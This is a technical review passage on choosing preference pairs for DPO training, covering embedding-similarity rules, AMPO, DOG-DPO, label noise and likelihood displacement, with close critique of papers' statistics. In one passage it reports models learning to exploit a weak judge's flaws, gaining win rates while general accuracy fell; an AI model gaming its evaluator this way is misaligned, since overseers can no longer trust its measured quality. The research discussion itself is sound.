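The easy rule considers only the distance between two responses. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, also take account of how typical each response is. (Another version of the paper has the title *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*.) They generate up to 128 candidates per prompt and choose two. With N candidates, a pair's score is

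$$m_i + m_j - \lambda \cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_k).$$

Here $m_i$ measures how closely response i resembles the other candidates. Jinnai and Honda use it as a stand-in for quality, because choosing the most typical output works well in tasks such as machine translation. The number λ controls how heavily the rule penalises similarity within the pair. When λ is zero, the rule picks the two most typical responses, and when λ is large enough, it picks the easy pair.

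In the six-response example, λ = 0 gives the responses at 25 and 70 degrees. λ = 0.5 gives those at 12 and 80, which is also the centroid pair, and λ = 1 already gives the easy pair, at 0 and 110. So for some prompts the centroid pair is a compromise between typicality and distance, but no fixed λ reproduces the centroid rule for every prompt.

Jinnai and Honda trained a Mistral model with DPO on pairs from AlpacaFarm prompts, using one reward model as the annotator and others as judges. The table shows the trained models' win rates against the model they started from.

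| Pair selection | Win rate, Eurus as judge | Win rate, PairRM as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random, three sampling settings | 57.1–57.9% | 55.5–56.2% |
| λ = 0 | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| λ = 0.5 | 60.3% | 56.4% |
| λ = 1 | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| λ = 2 | 59.8% | 57.4% |

Two typical responses made a worse pair than two random ones. With a penalty for similarity, the selected pairs did better than random ones, but by PairRM's judgement the best setting was only about a point ahead of the best random one. The best λ was either 2 or something smaller, depending on the judge, so it isn't clear from these results how far a developer should move towards the easy pair.

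*AMPO* (Active Multi-Preference Optimization; Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) trains on one good response and several bad ones at once, rather than on a single pair. It samples 32 responses per prompt, scores them all with a reward model, and uses the highest-scoring one as the positive. The simplest way to choose the negatives is to take the k lowest-scoring responses, but several of those may make nearly the same mistake.

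Their coreset variant deals with this by running K-means with k clusters and taking the lowest-scoring response from each cluster. A coreset is a small subset chosen to stand in for a larger set. Suppose the six responses in the example had these scores.

| Response | 0° | 12° | 25° | 70° | 80° | 110° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The positive is the response at 0 degrees. The two lowest-scoring responses, at 70 and 80, are also the hard pair, so training on both would teach the model largely the same thing. The coreset rule clusters the remaining five responses as {12, 25} and {70, 80, 110} and picks 12 and 70. It gives up the response at 80, which scores slightly lower than the one at 12, to include a different kind of negative.

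The training loss compares the positive with all the negatives together:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(y^+)}}{e^{s(y^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s(y_j^-)}}.$$

The score s is the log-probability of a response plus a term that depends on its reward. With a single negative response, the loss reduces to $-\log \sigma(s(y^+) - s(y^-))$, which has the same form as the DPO loss but without the reference model.

Gupta and colleagues tested the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model judges responses to a set of prompts. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length.

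| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4% | 26.9% |
| Best response against worst | 47.6% | 34.6% |
| Lowest-scoring negatives | 50.8% | 35.3% |
| Coreset negatives | 52.4% | 39.4% |

The methods in the last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how they choose negatives. The coreset rule is ahead by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference on that benchmark alone is weak evidence. On MT-Bench, the two methods scored 8.12 and 8.11 out of 10.

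Like the centroid rule, this rule uses K-means, but it takes the worst response in a cluster instead of the most central. It needs scores for all 32 candidates before it can choose, so it saves training time but doesn't reduce the amount of judging.

### Coverage of a whole dataset

All the rules so far apply to one prompt at a time, except the median split, which ranks every pair but doesn't compare the content of one pair with another's. Any of them can therefore select thousands of pairs that teach the same contrast. In safety data, for example, a typical easy pair would be a refusal and an answer that complies with a harmful request. After thousands of such pairs, a model may learn little from another.

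Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, try to select pairs that teach different things. (They are a separate group from the one that proposed the easy and hard subsets.) They combine five safety datasets containing 259,000 labelled pairs and keep 30,000, or 11.6%. Their method represents each pair by the difference between two embeddings:

$$z = h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-).$$

Here h is the response embedding as before, except that the model's input also includes the prompt. The vector z points from the rejected response to the chosen one. Subtraction cancels what the two embeddings share, including the common direction that pushes raw cosines towards 1. For embeddings of length 1, the squared length of z is 2 − 2cos, so easy pairs have longer difference vectors than hard pairs.

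DOG-DPO next uses principal component analysis to find the 50 main directions in which these vectors vary in the largest dataset, CValues-English. These are the anchor directions. It then finds 50 directions for each other dataset and removes any part that the anchor already covers. The residual directions that remain represent what is particular to that dataset. Zhang, Nian and colleagues gave the anchor directions labels such as "Refuse fraud / deception" and "Refuse violent crime planning" after reading the pairs that scored highest on them.

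Each pair then gets a feature vector made up of its squared components along the anchor and residual directions. To reduce noise, the residual features count for less if the pair is unusual for its dataset. The length of the vector is the pair's strength, q. The similarity between two pairs, K, is close to 1 when their features are nearly the same and close to 0 when they are very different.

DOG-DPO builds its subset one pair at a time, aiming for a large determinant in a matrix whose entries are $q_i q_j K_{ij}$. For two pairs, the determinant is

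$$q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - K^2).$$

Suppose the subset contains one pair of strength 1. Adding a near-duplicate of strength 2, with K = 0.9, gives a determinant of 4 × 0.19 = 0.76. Adding a pair of strength 1 with K = 0.1 instead gives 0.99. The weaker pair gives the larger determinant because it is less similar to the pair already in the subset. At each step, the method adds the pair with the highest weighted sum of the increase in the log determinant (weight 0.9) and the pair's own strength (weight 0.1).

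The results below are for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Robustness is the average share of attacks that fail, and utility is the average score on two tests, one of truthfulness and one involving toxic language.

| Training pairs | Robustness, 10,000 pairs | Robustness, 30,000 pairs | Utility, 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| K-means clustering | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
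| DOG-DPO without the determinant | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| DOG-DPO | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The determinant adds nearly 5 points of robustness with 10,000 pairs but only half a point with 30,000. Avoiding repetition probably matters more when the subset is smaller. On a smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, DOG-DPO again had higher robustness than K-means at 30,000 pairs, 0.77 against 0.75. The paper also claims that DOG-DPO has the best utility on this model among the selection methods that need less compute, but its table gives K-means 0.49 and DOG-DPO 0.47.

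When Zhang, Nian and colleagues selected pairs by strength alone, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 10.5% to 25.5%, and that of AutoDAN attacks rose from 2.9% to 21.4%. This selection resembles an easy rule applied across the whole dataset, although strength differs from low cosine similarity because it counts only certain directions and gives large components extra weight. The selection probably did badly because it chose too many pairs of the same sort.

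Squaring the components has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. If an annotator reverses a label, z changes sign, but its squared components along given anchor directions stay the same, so those features can't reveal a label error. With these features, the method also treats two pairs that push the model in opposite directions as duplicates, so it is less sensitive to direction than its description suggests.

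DOG-DPO saves computing time but not annotation. On four GPUs, embedding the data took 16 to 24 minutes, selecting the pairs took less than 15 seconds, and training on the 30,000 selected pairs took 45 to 90 minutes. Training on all 259,000 pairs would have taken about 6.5 to 13 hours. But computing z requires knowing which response is better, so every pair must be labelled first. The method would suit a developer who already has more labelled data than they have the computing time to train on. Zhang, Nian and colleagues have tested it only on safety data, where the chosen and rejected responses usually differ sharply, and they leave open whether it works when the responses are more similar.

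## What training on each subset produced

Zhang and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion) on their subsets. All three are base models from 2023 and are small and weak by current standards. They first posted the paper in September 2024, and the latest revision, from June 2025, still uses only these models.

They fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses to get a reference model, then ran DPO separately on each subset for one epoch. During training, they measured the margin and the loss on held-out test pairs. Afterwards they asked GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with the reference model's. SHP-2 is the cleaner test because its four subsets share the same prompts.

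### Margins on the Reddit data

Each SHP-2 training subset had about 11,000 pairs, and the test set had about 1,900. These are the final test margins.

| Model | Centroid | Easy | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.54 | 2.33 | 2.23 | 1.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.65 | 3.28 | 3.18 | 2.85 |

Centroid pairs give the largest margin for all three models, followed by easy, random and hard pairs. Compared with random pairs, the margin is 0.23 to 0.47 higher for centroid pairs, 0.04 to 0.10 higher for easy pairs, and 0.33 to 0.40 lower for hard pairs. So on this measure, avoiding the hard pair matters much more than picking the easiest one. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the margins vary between repeated runs, and a lead of 0.04 could easily be chance.

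The margins also rise from the smallest model to the largest, but that doesn't show that larger models gain more from preference data. Phi-1.5 trained in batches of 64 pairs and Llama 2 in batches of 16, so Llama 2 got four times as many updates from the same number of pairs. The scale of the margins is also uncertain, because the paper gives two formulas for the implicit reward, one with β and one without. Neither problem affects comparisons within a row.

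The test loss is a useful check on the margin, because a model can raise its margin without ranking more pairs correctly. The loss rises sharply if the model is confidently wrong. Training on the hard subset gave the highest loss as well as the lowest margin, which makes its poor result more believable.

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 prompts from the SHP-2 test set for the GPT-4 comparison. They report that the centroid model had the highest win rate and the easy model the "biggest" lose rate, yet they conclude that both subsets make a model safer and more helpful. Perhaps they meant "smallest". If "biggest" is correct, the comparison is evidence against easy pairs on SHP-2.

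The sample answers in the paper show how limited these models are. In one prompt, a self-taught musician asks how to understand non-functional harmony, in which chords don't pull towards a home key in the usual way. The answer from the model trained on centroid pairs is to think of it as a kind of noise that the instruments create. The answers from the models trained on hard pairs and on random pairs both begin with the claim that he is missing the point. None of the answers, as printed, explains the term. A high win rate on such prompts means that GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of an equally limited reference model.

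### The middle pair

Zhang and colleagues explain the centroid result by describing that subset as a mixture of easy and random pairs. Such a mixture should give a margin between those of the easy and random subsets, or about 1.20 for Phi-1.5, but the centroid subset reached 1.41.

A better explanation is that, with three responses, the centroid rule selects either the easy pair or the middle one. If adding middle pairs to easy ones raises the margin above that of easy pairs alone, the middle pairs may be the best of the three kinds.

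Some rough arithmetic shows how good they would have to be. Suppose that margins average linearly, so that a model trained on a mixture of pairs gets the average of the margins that each kind would give alone. The random subset contains the easy, middle and hard pairs in roughly equal shares. Writing R, E, M and H for the margins from random, easy, middle and hard pairs,

$$R = \frac{E+M+H}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M = 3R - E - H.$$

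For Phi-1.5, this gives 3 × 1.18 − 1.22 − 0.78 = 1.54. The centroid subset provides a second estimate. If half of its pairs are easy and half are middle pairs, its margin C is (E + M)/2, so M = 2C − E, which is 1.60 for Phi-1.5.

| Model | Easy, measured | Middle, implied by the random subset | Middle, implied by the centroid subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.22 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.33 | 2.48 | 2.75 |
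| Llama 2 7B | 3.28 | 3.41 | 4.02 |

All six estimates are higher than the easy margin, but they are still conjecture because Zhang and colleagues didn't train any model on the middle pairs alone. The two estimates nearly agree for Phi-1.5 but are 0.61 apart for Llama 2, so at least one assumption must be badly wrong for Llama 2. A model may well learn more from a mixture than the average of what it would learn from each part. The centroid rule also behaves differently for the prompts that have four responses. The code's tie-breaking could also have filled the centroid subset with popular comments, which would raise its margin for a reason unrelated to similarity.

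The first estimate is also sensitive to errors in the random margin, because it multiplies that margin by three. If the margin were 0.05 too high, the estimate would be 0.15 too high, enough to remove the middle pair's lead for both Pythia and Llama 2. The second estimate is less sensitive to errors of that size but depends more on how the clustering worked.

Middle pairs could plausibly do well because their labels may be more reliable than those of hard pairs, while their responses differ in fewer ways than those of easy pairs. Testing this would require one more training run per model, on the same prompts and with the same number of pairs. If the middle subset matched or beat the centroid one, a developer with three candidates could sort the pairs by similarity and take the middle one, without clustering.

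### Win rates on HH-RLHF

On HH-RLHF, the easy and hard subsets are the two halves of the median split. Zhang and colleagues again used GPT-4 to judge responses to 100 test prompts. The table gives each model's win rate against its own reference model.

| Data and model | Easy | Random | Hard | Easy minus random | Hard minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Phi-1.5 | 55% | 54% | 53% | +1 | −1 |
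| Harmlessness, Pythia | 69% | 64% | 65% | +5 | +1 |
| Harmlessness, Llama 2 | 72% | 67% | 66% | +5 | −1 |
| Helpfulness, Phi-1.5 | 76% | 71% | 72% | +5 | +1 |
| Helpfulness, Pythia | 72% | 71% | 66% | +1 | −5 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 2 | 80% | 76% | 78% | +4 | +2 |

The easy subset has the highest win rate in all six rows and leads the random subset by an average of 3.5 points. This is the paper's best evidence for choosing dissimilar pairs.

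The evidence against hard pairs is much weaker. The hard subset beats the random one in three of the six rows, although Zhang and colleagues write that hard examples could hurt performance and that the win rates make this evident. On average the hard subset is half a point behind, but it would be slightly ahead without the row for Pythia on helpfulness. Every model trained on hard pairs also beat its reference model, with win rates from 53% to 78%. Training on hard pairs therefore seems to have helped, and by this measure about as much as training on random ones.

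GPT-4 could also declare a tie, so the lose rates add some information to the win rates. For Pythia on helpfulness, the easy model won 72% of the comparisons and lost 27%, while the random model won 71% and lost 26%. Wins minus losses come to 45 points for both. The easy subset still leads on this measure in the other five rows. Zhang and colleagues say that the easy models have a lower lose rate than the others, but the Pythia helpfulness row is the exception.

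The test margins and losses show a clearer pattern than the win rates. On both parts of HH-RLHF, the easy subset did better than the random one and the hard subset did worse. With about 1,500 test pairs for each part, these measures are probably less noisy than a win rate from 100 prompts. But they measure how well a model reproduces the dataset's preferences, while the win rates measure how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers.

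A model can also widen its margin without becoming more likely to produce the chosen response. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the easy subset left the implicit rewards of both responses in the training pairs lower, and further apart, than training on the hard subset did. For example, one model might give the chosen and rejected responses rewards of −1 and −3, and another might give them 0 and −1. The first model has the larger margin (2 rather than 1), but the second gives the chosen response a higher probability.

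This seems to conflict with *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which links falling probabilities for chosen responses to pairs whose responses are similar. However, that paper uses a different similarity score, computed from hidden states that also depend on the prompt, so the two scores could rank the same pairs differently.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the easy subset's advantage to fewer label errors, citing a check in which GPT-4 relabelled some of the pairs. The two halves also contain different prompts, which could explain some of the advantage. On SHP-2, where prompt differences can't be the cause, the easy subset's margin is only slightly larger than the random subset's.

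### How much 100 prompts can show

Zhang and colleagues report standard errors of 0.042 to 0.045 for their win rates and a 90% margin of error of 0.0074. The decimal point in the margin is misplaced. A 90% margin is 1.645 times the standard error, and 1.645 × 0.045 = 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. The printed margin makes a one-point lead look significant, but even a five-point lead is within the correct margin for a single win rate.

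The standard errors are also slightly too low for some rows. For a win rate p measured on n prompts, ignoring ties, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a 54% win rate on 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.050 and the margin of error at 90% confidence is 8.2 points. So none of the Phi-1.5 models trained on harmlessness data is clearly better than its own reference model, let alone another Phi-1.5 model.

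A difference between two win rates is more uncertain than either rate alone. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points and the 90% margin is about 10.5 points. The largest difference in the table is 6 points, between the easy and hard subsets.

If the models answered the same prompts, a paired comparison would be more precise, because some prompts are easy or difficult for every model. But it would probably still be too imprecise to establish a difference from a single row. Suppose two models got different results on only 11 of the 100 prompts, with the easy model doing better on eight and the random model on three. The easy model would lead by 5 points, which is less than the 90% margin of about 5.4. Because the models write different answers, their results would probably differ on many more prompts than that, which would widen the margin.

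All six differences favour the easy subset, which adds some evidence that it is better. If the two subsets were equally good and the six comparisons were independent, the easy subset would do better in all six 1.6% of the time (1 in 64), and one subset or the other would do so about 3% of the time.

But the comparisons aren't independent. For each part of HH-RLHF, the three models trained on overlapping data and had the same judge. If GPT-4 rates a style more highly and that style is more common in the easy half, it could favour the easy model every time. If the models also shared their test prompts or their random half, an unlucky draw would affect all three comparisons. At the extreme, the six results would amount to only two, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, and both would favour the easy subset by chance 1 time in 4. The probability of getting these results by chance is therefore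 somewhere between 1 in 64 and 1 in 4. Treating the tied row as a tie weakens the evidence a little further.

Averaged across the comparisons, the easy subset leads by 3.5 points, with a 90% margin of about 4.3 points if the errors in all the win rates are independent. Shared prompts could make the true margin smaller, while shared data and a shared judge could make it larger. None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't measure. A modest advantage for easy pairs is more likely than not, but its size is uncertain. Establishing a lead of a few points would take far more than 100 prompts.

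### The claimed saving in labels

According to the abstract, the method saves "up to 65%" of annotators' work, and the body gives a range of 28% to 65%. The HH-RLHF pairs already had labels, so no annotators took part in this test. Zhang and colleagues tracked the test margin during training and compared how many examples the easy and random runs needed to reach the same margin.

If the random run reaches some margin after 21,000 pairs, the easy run reaches it after about 7,350 pairs with a 65% saving, or about 15,100 with a 28% saving. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a label costs between $0.10 and $1 per prompt, so the larger saving would be worth roughly $1,400 to $13,700.

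A developer could save that money only if she needed labels for nothing except the selected pairs. Zhang and colleagues also needed labels for the reference model, because they made it by fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the whole training set, including the half that the easy rule leaves out. The paper points out that a developer could fine-tune on other data instead, but the reported saving comes from models that had already used all the labels.

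Reaching the same margin also doesn't necessarily mean reaching the same quality. Training on the easy subset raises the margin quickly, partly by lowering the implicit reward of rejected responses. Showing a saving in labels would require comparing the answers of a model trained on fewer easy pairs with those of a model trained on more random pairs. The paper's win rates all come from models that had finished training on subsets of equal size, so they give little evidence of how good the easy model was when it reached the same margin.

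The crossing points are approximate as well. Zhang and colleagues evaluated Phi-1.5 and Pythia every 3,000 examples, which is 14% of a 21,000-pair subset, and Llama 2 every 1,000 examples, or about 5%. If the learning rate falls during a run, a model stopped partway also differs from one trained on a schedule planned for the smaller number of pairs.

Another drawback of the median split is that it sets aside half of the prompts. A developer who wants 10,000 easy pairs has to write or collect 20,000 prompts and generate two responses to each. The extra responses cost little to generate, but good prompts may be expensive in a specialised field. Choosing one pair from several responses to each prompt avoids setting prompts aside. The SHP-2 experiment used that method, but the claimed saving comes from HH-RLHF.

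### Other loss functions

Zhang and colleagues also tried the subsets with two alternatives to DPO. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) penalises a model until the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one by a set amount. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a squared error to push the difference between the responses towards a fixed target, which should reduce overfitting.

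| Training subset | Margin with SLiC | Margin with IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.48 | 1.43 |
| Random | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Hard | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The margins follow the same order as with DPO, and the hard subset again falls much further below random than the easy subset rises above it. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary, and it is unclear which dataset they used. They name the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF in the text but SHP-2 in the caption. The text is probably right, because the paper gives no centroid result here and HH-RLHF has no separate centroid subset. The caption is also identical to that of the main SHP-2 table, so someone may have copied it by mistake.

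For IPO, a larger margin isn't necessarily better, because the loss also penalises margins above its target. The results suggest that the ordering of margins doesn't depend on one loss function, but without win rates we can't tell whether the models' answers improved in the same way.

### Newer and larger models

No published work appears to replicate these experiments on newer or larger models. Zhang and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to test a model with 70 billion parameters and that their method needs further study above 10 billion. They note that Meta filtered out similar samples when it trained Llama 3 but gave no technical details or rigorous analysis of the effect. Gupta and colleagues' coreset experiment used a newer model but didn't compare easy, hard and centroid pairs.

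*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test. It compared random pairs with actively selected ones on Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using data from both parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback. The models were trained with online DPO, in which the model generates new candidate responses and a judge labels the selected pairs throughout training.

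The active method picks the prompts the model is most uncertain about, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It had no consistent advantage over random selection. For Qwen3-1.7B with a strong reward model as the judge, both methods had win rates of around 50% to 60%, with no meaningful difference. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection did worse than random. Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long with active selection.

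Oh and colleagues did not test embedding similarity, and they list diversity-based methods among those they left out. In online DPO, a random rule also selects from fresh responses generated by the current model, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a fixed dataset. Oh and colleagues suggest that these fresh responses are already so informative that careful selection adds little. If so, an easy or centroid rule might face the same limit, but that would need to be tested.

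Oh and colleagues' results expose two gaps in the older experiments. The first is variation between training runs. When they trained Gemma-2B on random harmlessness pairs with a safety-specific judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks changed by an average of −9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90. Some of the runs had collapsed. With active selection, the average change was +0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The newer models in the study were much more stable, but for a small, older model the choice of random seed could matter more than the choice of subset.

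The other gap is the lack of any test of general ability. When Oh and colleagues used a weak judge, models reached win rates above 90% while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so a model could learn to exploit the judge's flaws. Zhang and colleagues were less exposed to this problem, because people had labelled their data and GPT-4 judged the answers. Even so, margins and win rates don't measure whether training on one subset damaged skills that the test prompts didn't require.

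Some later work on pair selection seems to favour similar responses. *DCRM* gives its best scores to pairs with a small distance between the responses and a large reward gap, reasoning that such pairs contain few irrelevant differences. Across three common types of preference dataset, higher average scores were associated with more effective training, and choosing pairs for high scores gave better models than the original datasets. This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for easy pairs. A developer who knows the reward gap can look for similar responses that clearly differ in quality. The easy rule selects pairs before anyone has scored the responses, so any benefit may arise because dissimilar responses also tend to differ more in quality.

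## How very similar and very different pairs can each mislead training

In every comparison that Zhang and colleagues ran, the hard subset gave the lowest margin. They blame label errors, because annotators more often pick the wrong response when the two are similar and difficult to tell apart. But similar responses can also cause trouble when every label is right, because of the way DPO uses a pair. Very different responses differ in so many ways that a model can learn a difference that doesn't matter to anyone.

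### Label errors in similar pairs

To check their explanation, Zhang and colleagues drew random samples of 200 pairs from the easy and hard subsets of HH-RLHF, and from the whole dataset as a baseline. They had GPT-4 relabel the pairs and counted how often its choice matched the recorded label. It agreed least often on hard pairs and most often on easy ones.

A disagreement doesn't prove that the recorded label is wrong. Suppose the annotator and GPT-4 are each right 80% of the time, independently. They will agree on 68% of pairs (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%), so GPT-4 will dispute 32% of the labels although only 20% are wrong. If two responses are equally good, neither choice is an error, and the two judges will still disagree half the time. Agreement can mislead too, since GPT-4 and the annotators may both favour longer answers. Each sample also has only 200 pairs, so a difference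 of 7 points between two subsets could be chance.

Still, the pattern is what one would expect if similar responses tend to be close in quality, and a simple calculation shows how expensive the errors could be. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight. A correct label pushes the model some distance $g$ in the right direction, and a reversed label pushes it the same distance in the wrong one. If a share $e$ of the labels is reversed, the average push is

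$$(1-e)\,g - e\,g = (1-2e)\,g.$$

Suppose 10% of easy pairs and 35% of hard pairs have the wrong label. If each wrong label cancels out one correct label, the easy pairs keep 80% of their training signal and the hard pairs keep only 30%. A correctly labelled hard pair would then have to teach the model about 2.7 times as much (0.8/0.3) as a correctly labelled easy pair for the two sets to be equally useful. At an error rate of 50%, the correct and wrong labels would cancel out completely.

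Later in training the balance gets worse, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks against their label. Suppose a model has learnt the right preference for a group of similar pairs, with a difference of $d$ between the implicit rewards. The correct labels now have a weight of $\sigma(-d)$ and the reversed ones a weight of $\sigma(d)$. The two pushes cancel when

$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-d) = e\,\sigma(d), \qquad \text{or} \qquad d = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

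With 10% errors, the model stops at a difference of 2.2. With 35% errors, it stops at 0.62, even if it ranks every pair correctly. So noisy labels can lower a model's margin by making it less confident, without making it worse at telling good responses from bad. This may partly explain why the hard subsets of Zhang and colleagues had clearly lower margins than the random ones but nearly the same win rates.

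Zhang and colleagues conclude that label errors cancel out any benefit from training on hard pairs. But they didn't correct the labels on those pairs and train again, which they would have needed to do to show this.

They also cite Llama 3 as a precedent for removing similar pairs. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), mentions discarding "samples with similar responses", but the context suggests this means similar in quality. Annotators compared responses from two different models and rated the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained only on pairs with one of the top two ratings. This is much closer to filtering by reward gap than by embeddings, and Meta could do it only after annotators had judged each pair.

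Annotators also improved some chosen responses, either by editing them or by prompting the model to refine its own answer. This gave three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. A lightly edited response and its original would have very similar embeddings, so Meta probably trained on some very similar pairs deliberately.

### What remains when the gradients cancel

Each step of training moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write out this direction for DPO, which for a single pair is

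$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-)-\hat r(x,y^+)\big)\,\big(g^+ - g^-\big).$$

Here $g^+$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability (the direction that raises it fastest), and $g^-$ is the same for the rejected response.

The log-probability of a response is a sum with one term for each token. If two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words are identical and drop out of $g^+ - g^-$. After the first difference, the model sees the remaining tokens in different contexts, so their terms no longer match exactly, but they may still be close. If the two gradients have the same length $G$ and a cosine of $c$, their difference has length

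$$G\sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

That is 1.41G for unrelated gradients, 0.45G when the cosine is 0.9, and 0.14G when it is 0.99. In the last case, the pair's update to the model is only a tenth as large as that from a pair with unrelated gradients.

A small gradient from a pair of similar responses can still be useful, because the part that cancels comes from what the responses share, which doesn't help tell them apart. With the two paracetamol answers, most of what remains should concern the dose. The small size matters more when a batch also contains very different pairs, whose larger gradients can outweigh it. A high embedding cosine also doesn't guarantee that the gradients cancel. In some models, unrelated texts have embedding cosines above 0.9, and the gradients depend on much more than the average hidden state.

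The gradients can also interact in a more harmful way. After a small step, the two log-probabilities change approximately in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: } \lVert g^+\rVert^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-, \qquad \text{rejected: } g^+\!\cdot g^- - \lVert g^-\rVert^2.$$

Subtracting the rejected response's change from the chosen response's change gives $\lVert g^+ - g^-\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the model never moves away from the labelled ranking. But the chosen response becomes less probable whenever $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is greater than $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$. For example, if $g^+ = (2,0)$ and $g^- = (3,1)$, the change is 4 − 6 = −2 for the chosen response and 6 − 10 = −4 for the rejected one. Both become less probable, but the loss still falls because the rejected response drops further.

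The DPO loss can fall even when training makes the chosen response less likely. Cho and colleagues consider a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Suppose that training cuts these to 0.04 and 0.001. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, although the chosen response is now ten times less likely. The two responses' combined probability drops from 0.5 to 0.041, so almost all of the probability now goes to responses that no annotator has compared.

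### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* introduces the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the probability of chosen responses while the training loss goes down. This is harmless if the probability moves to paraphrases of the chosen response. To find out where the probability goes, the researchers used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model to say in one token whether it agrees. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies and then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt, repeating this for ten prompts.

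| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token, start and lowest point | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |

In the first row, the displacement is harmless because "yes" means the same thing as "Yes". In the other rows, the two tokens have similar meanings, but some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

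An invented example shows how this can happen. A language model has a vector for every token, and scores the token by the inner product of that vector with the current hidden state. Suppose the first coordinate represents agreement and the second represents plainness, and the vectors are (−3, 1) for No, (−4, −1) for Never and (3, 1) for Yes. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of No minus Never, which is (1, 2). Because No and Never both express disagreement, and Never does so more strongly, the difference points slightly towards agreement. After a step of that size, the score of Yes goes up by 5, that of No goes down by 1 and that of Never goes down by 6. If the probabilities were 85% for No, 10% for Never and 5% for Yes, they are now about 4%, almost zero and 96%. No has increased its lead over Never, as the label required, and the model answers Yes. (Real training changes the token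 vectors as well.)

For longer responses, the researchers derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES} = H^+\!\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the last-layer hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, given the prompt, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The formula has the same form as the condition for the chosen response to lose probability, but uses hidden states instead of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

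The score tends to be high when the rejected response is the longer one. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states are positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the first part of the formula. The researchers therefore filtered data with a version that uses averages instead of sums. If every average had norm 1, this version would equal the cosine similarity minus 1 and would rank pairs exactly as cosine does. It is closely related to the similarity score that defines easy and hard pairs, but real averages vary in norm and these hidden states depend on the prompt. It also depends on which response was chosen, so a developer can't calculate it until the pair is labeled.

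To test the CHES score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two datasets, took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, and trained models on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher CHES scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, edit distance and the inner product of the last hidden states, didn't predict the falls. The researchers didn't compare CHES with the cosine similarity of averaged embeddings.

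### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The same paper shows how displacement can affect safety training. The researchers took two models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. If both responses got the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

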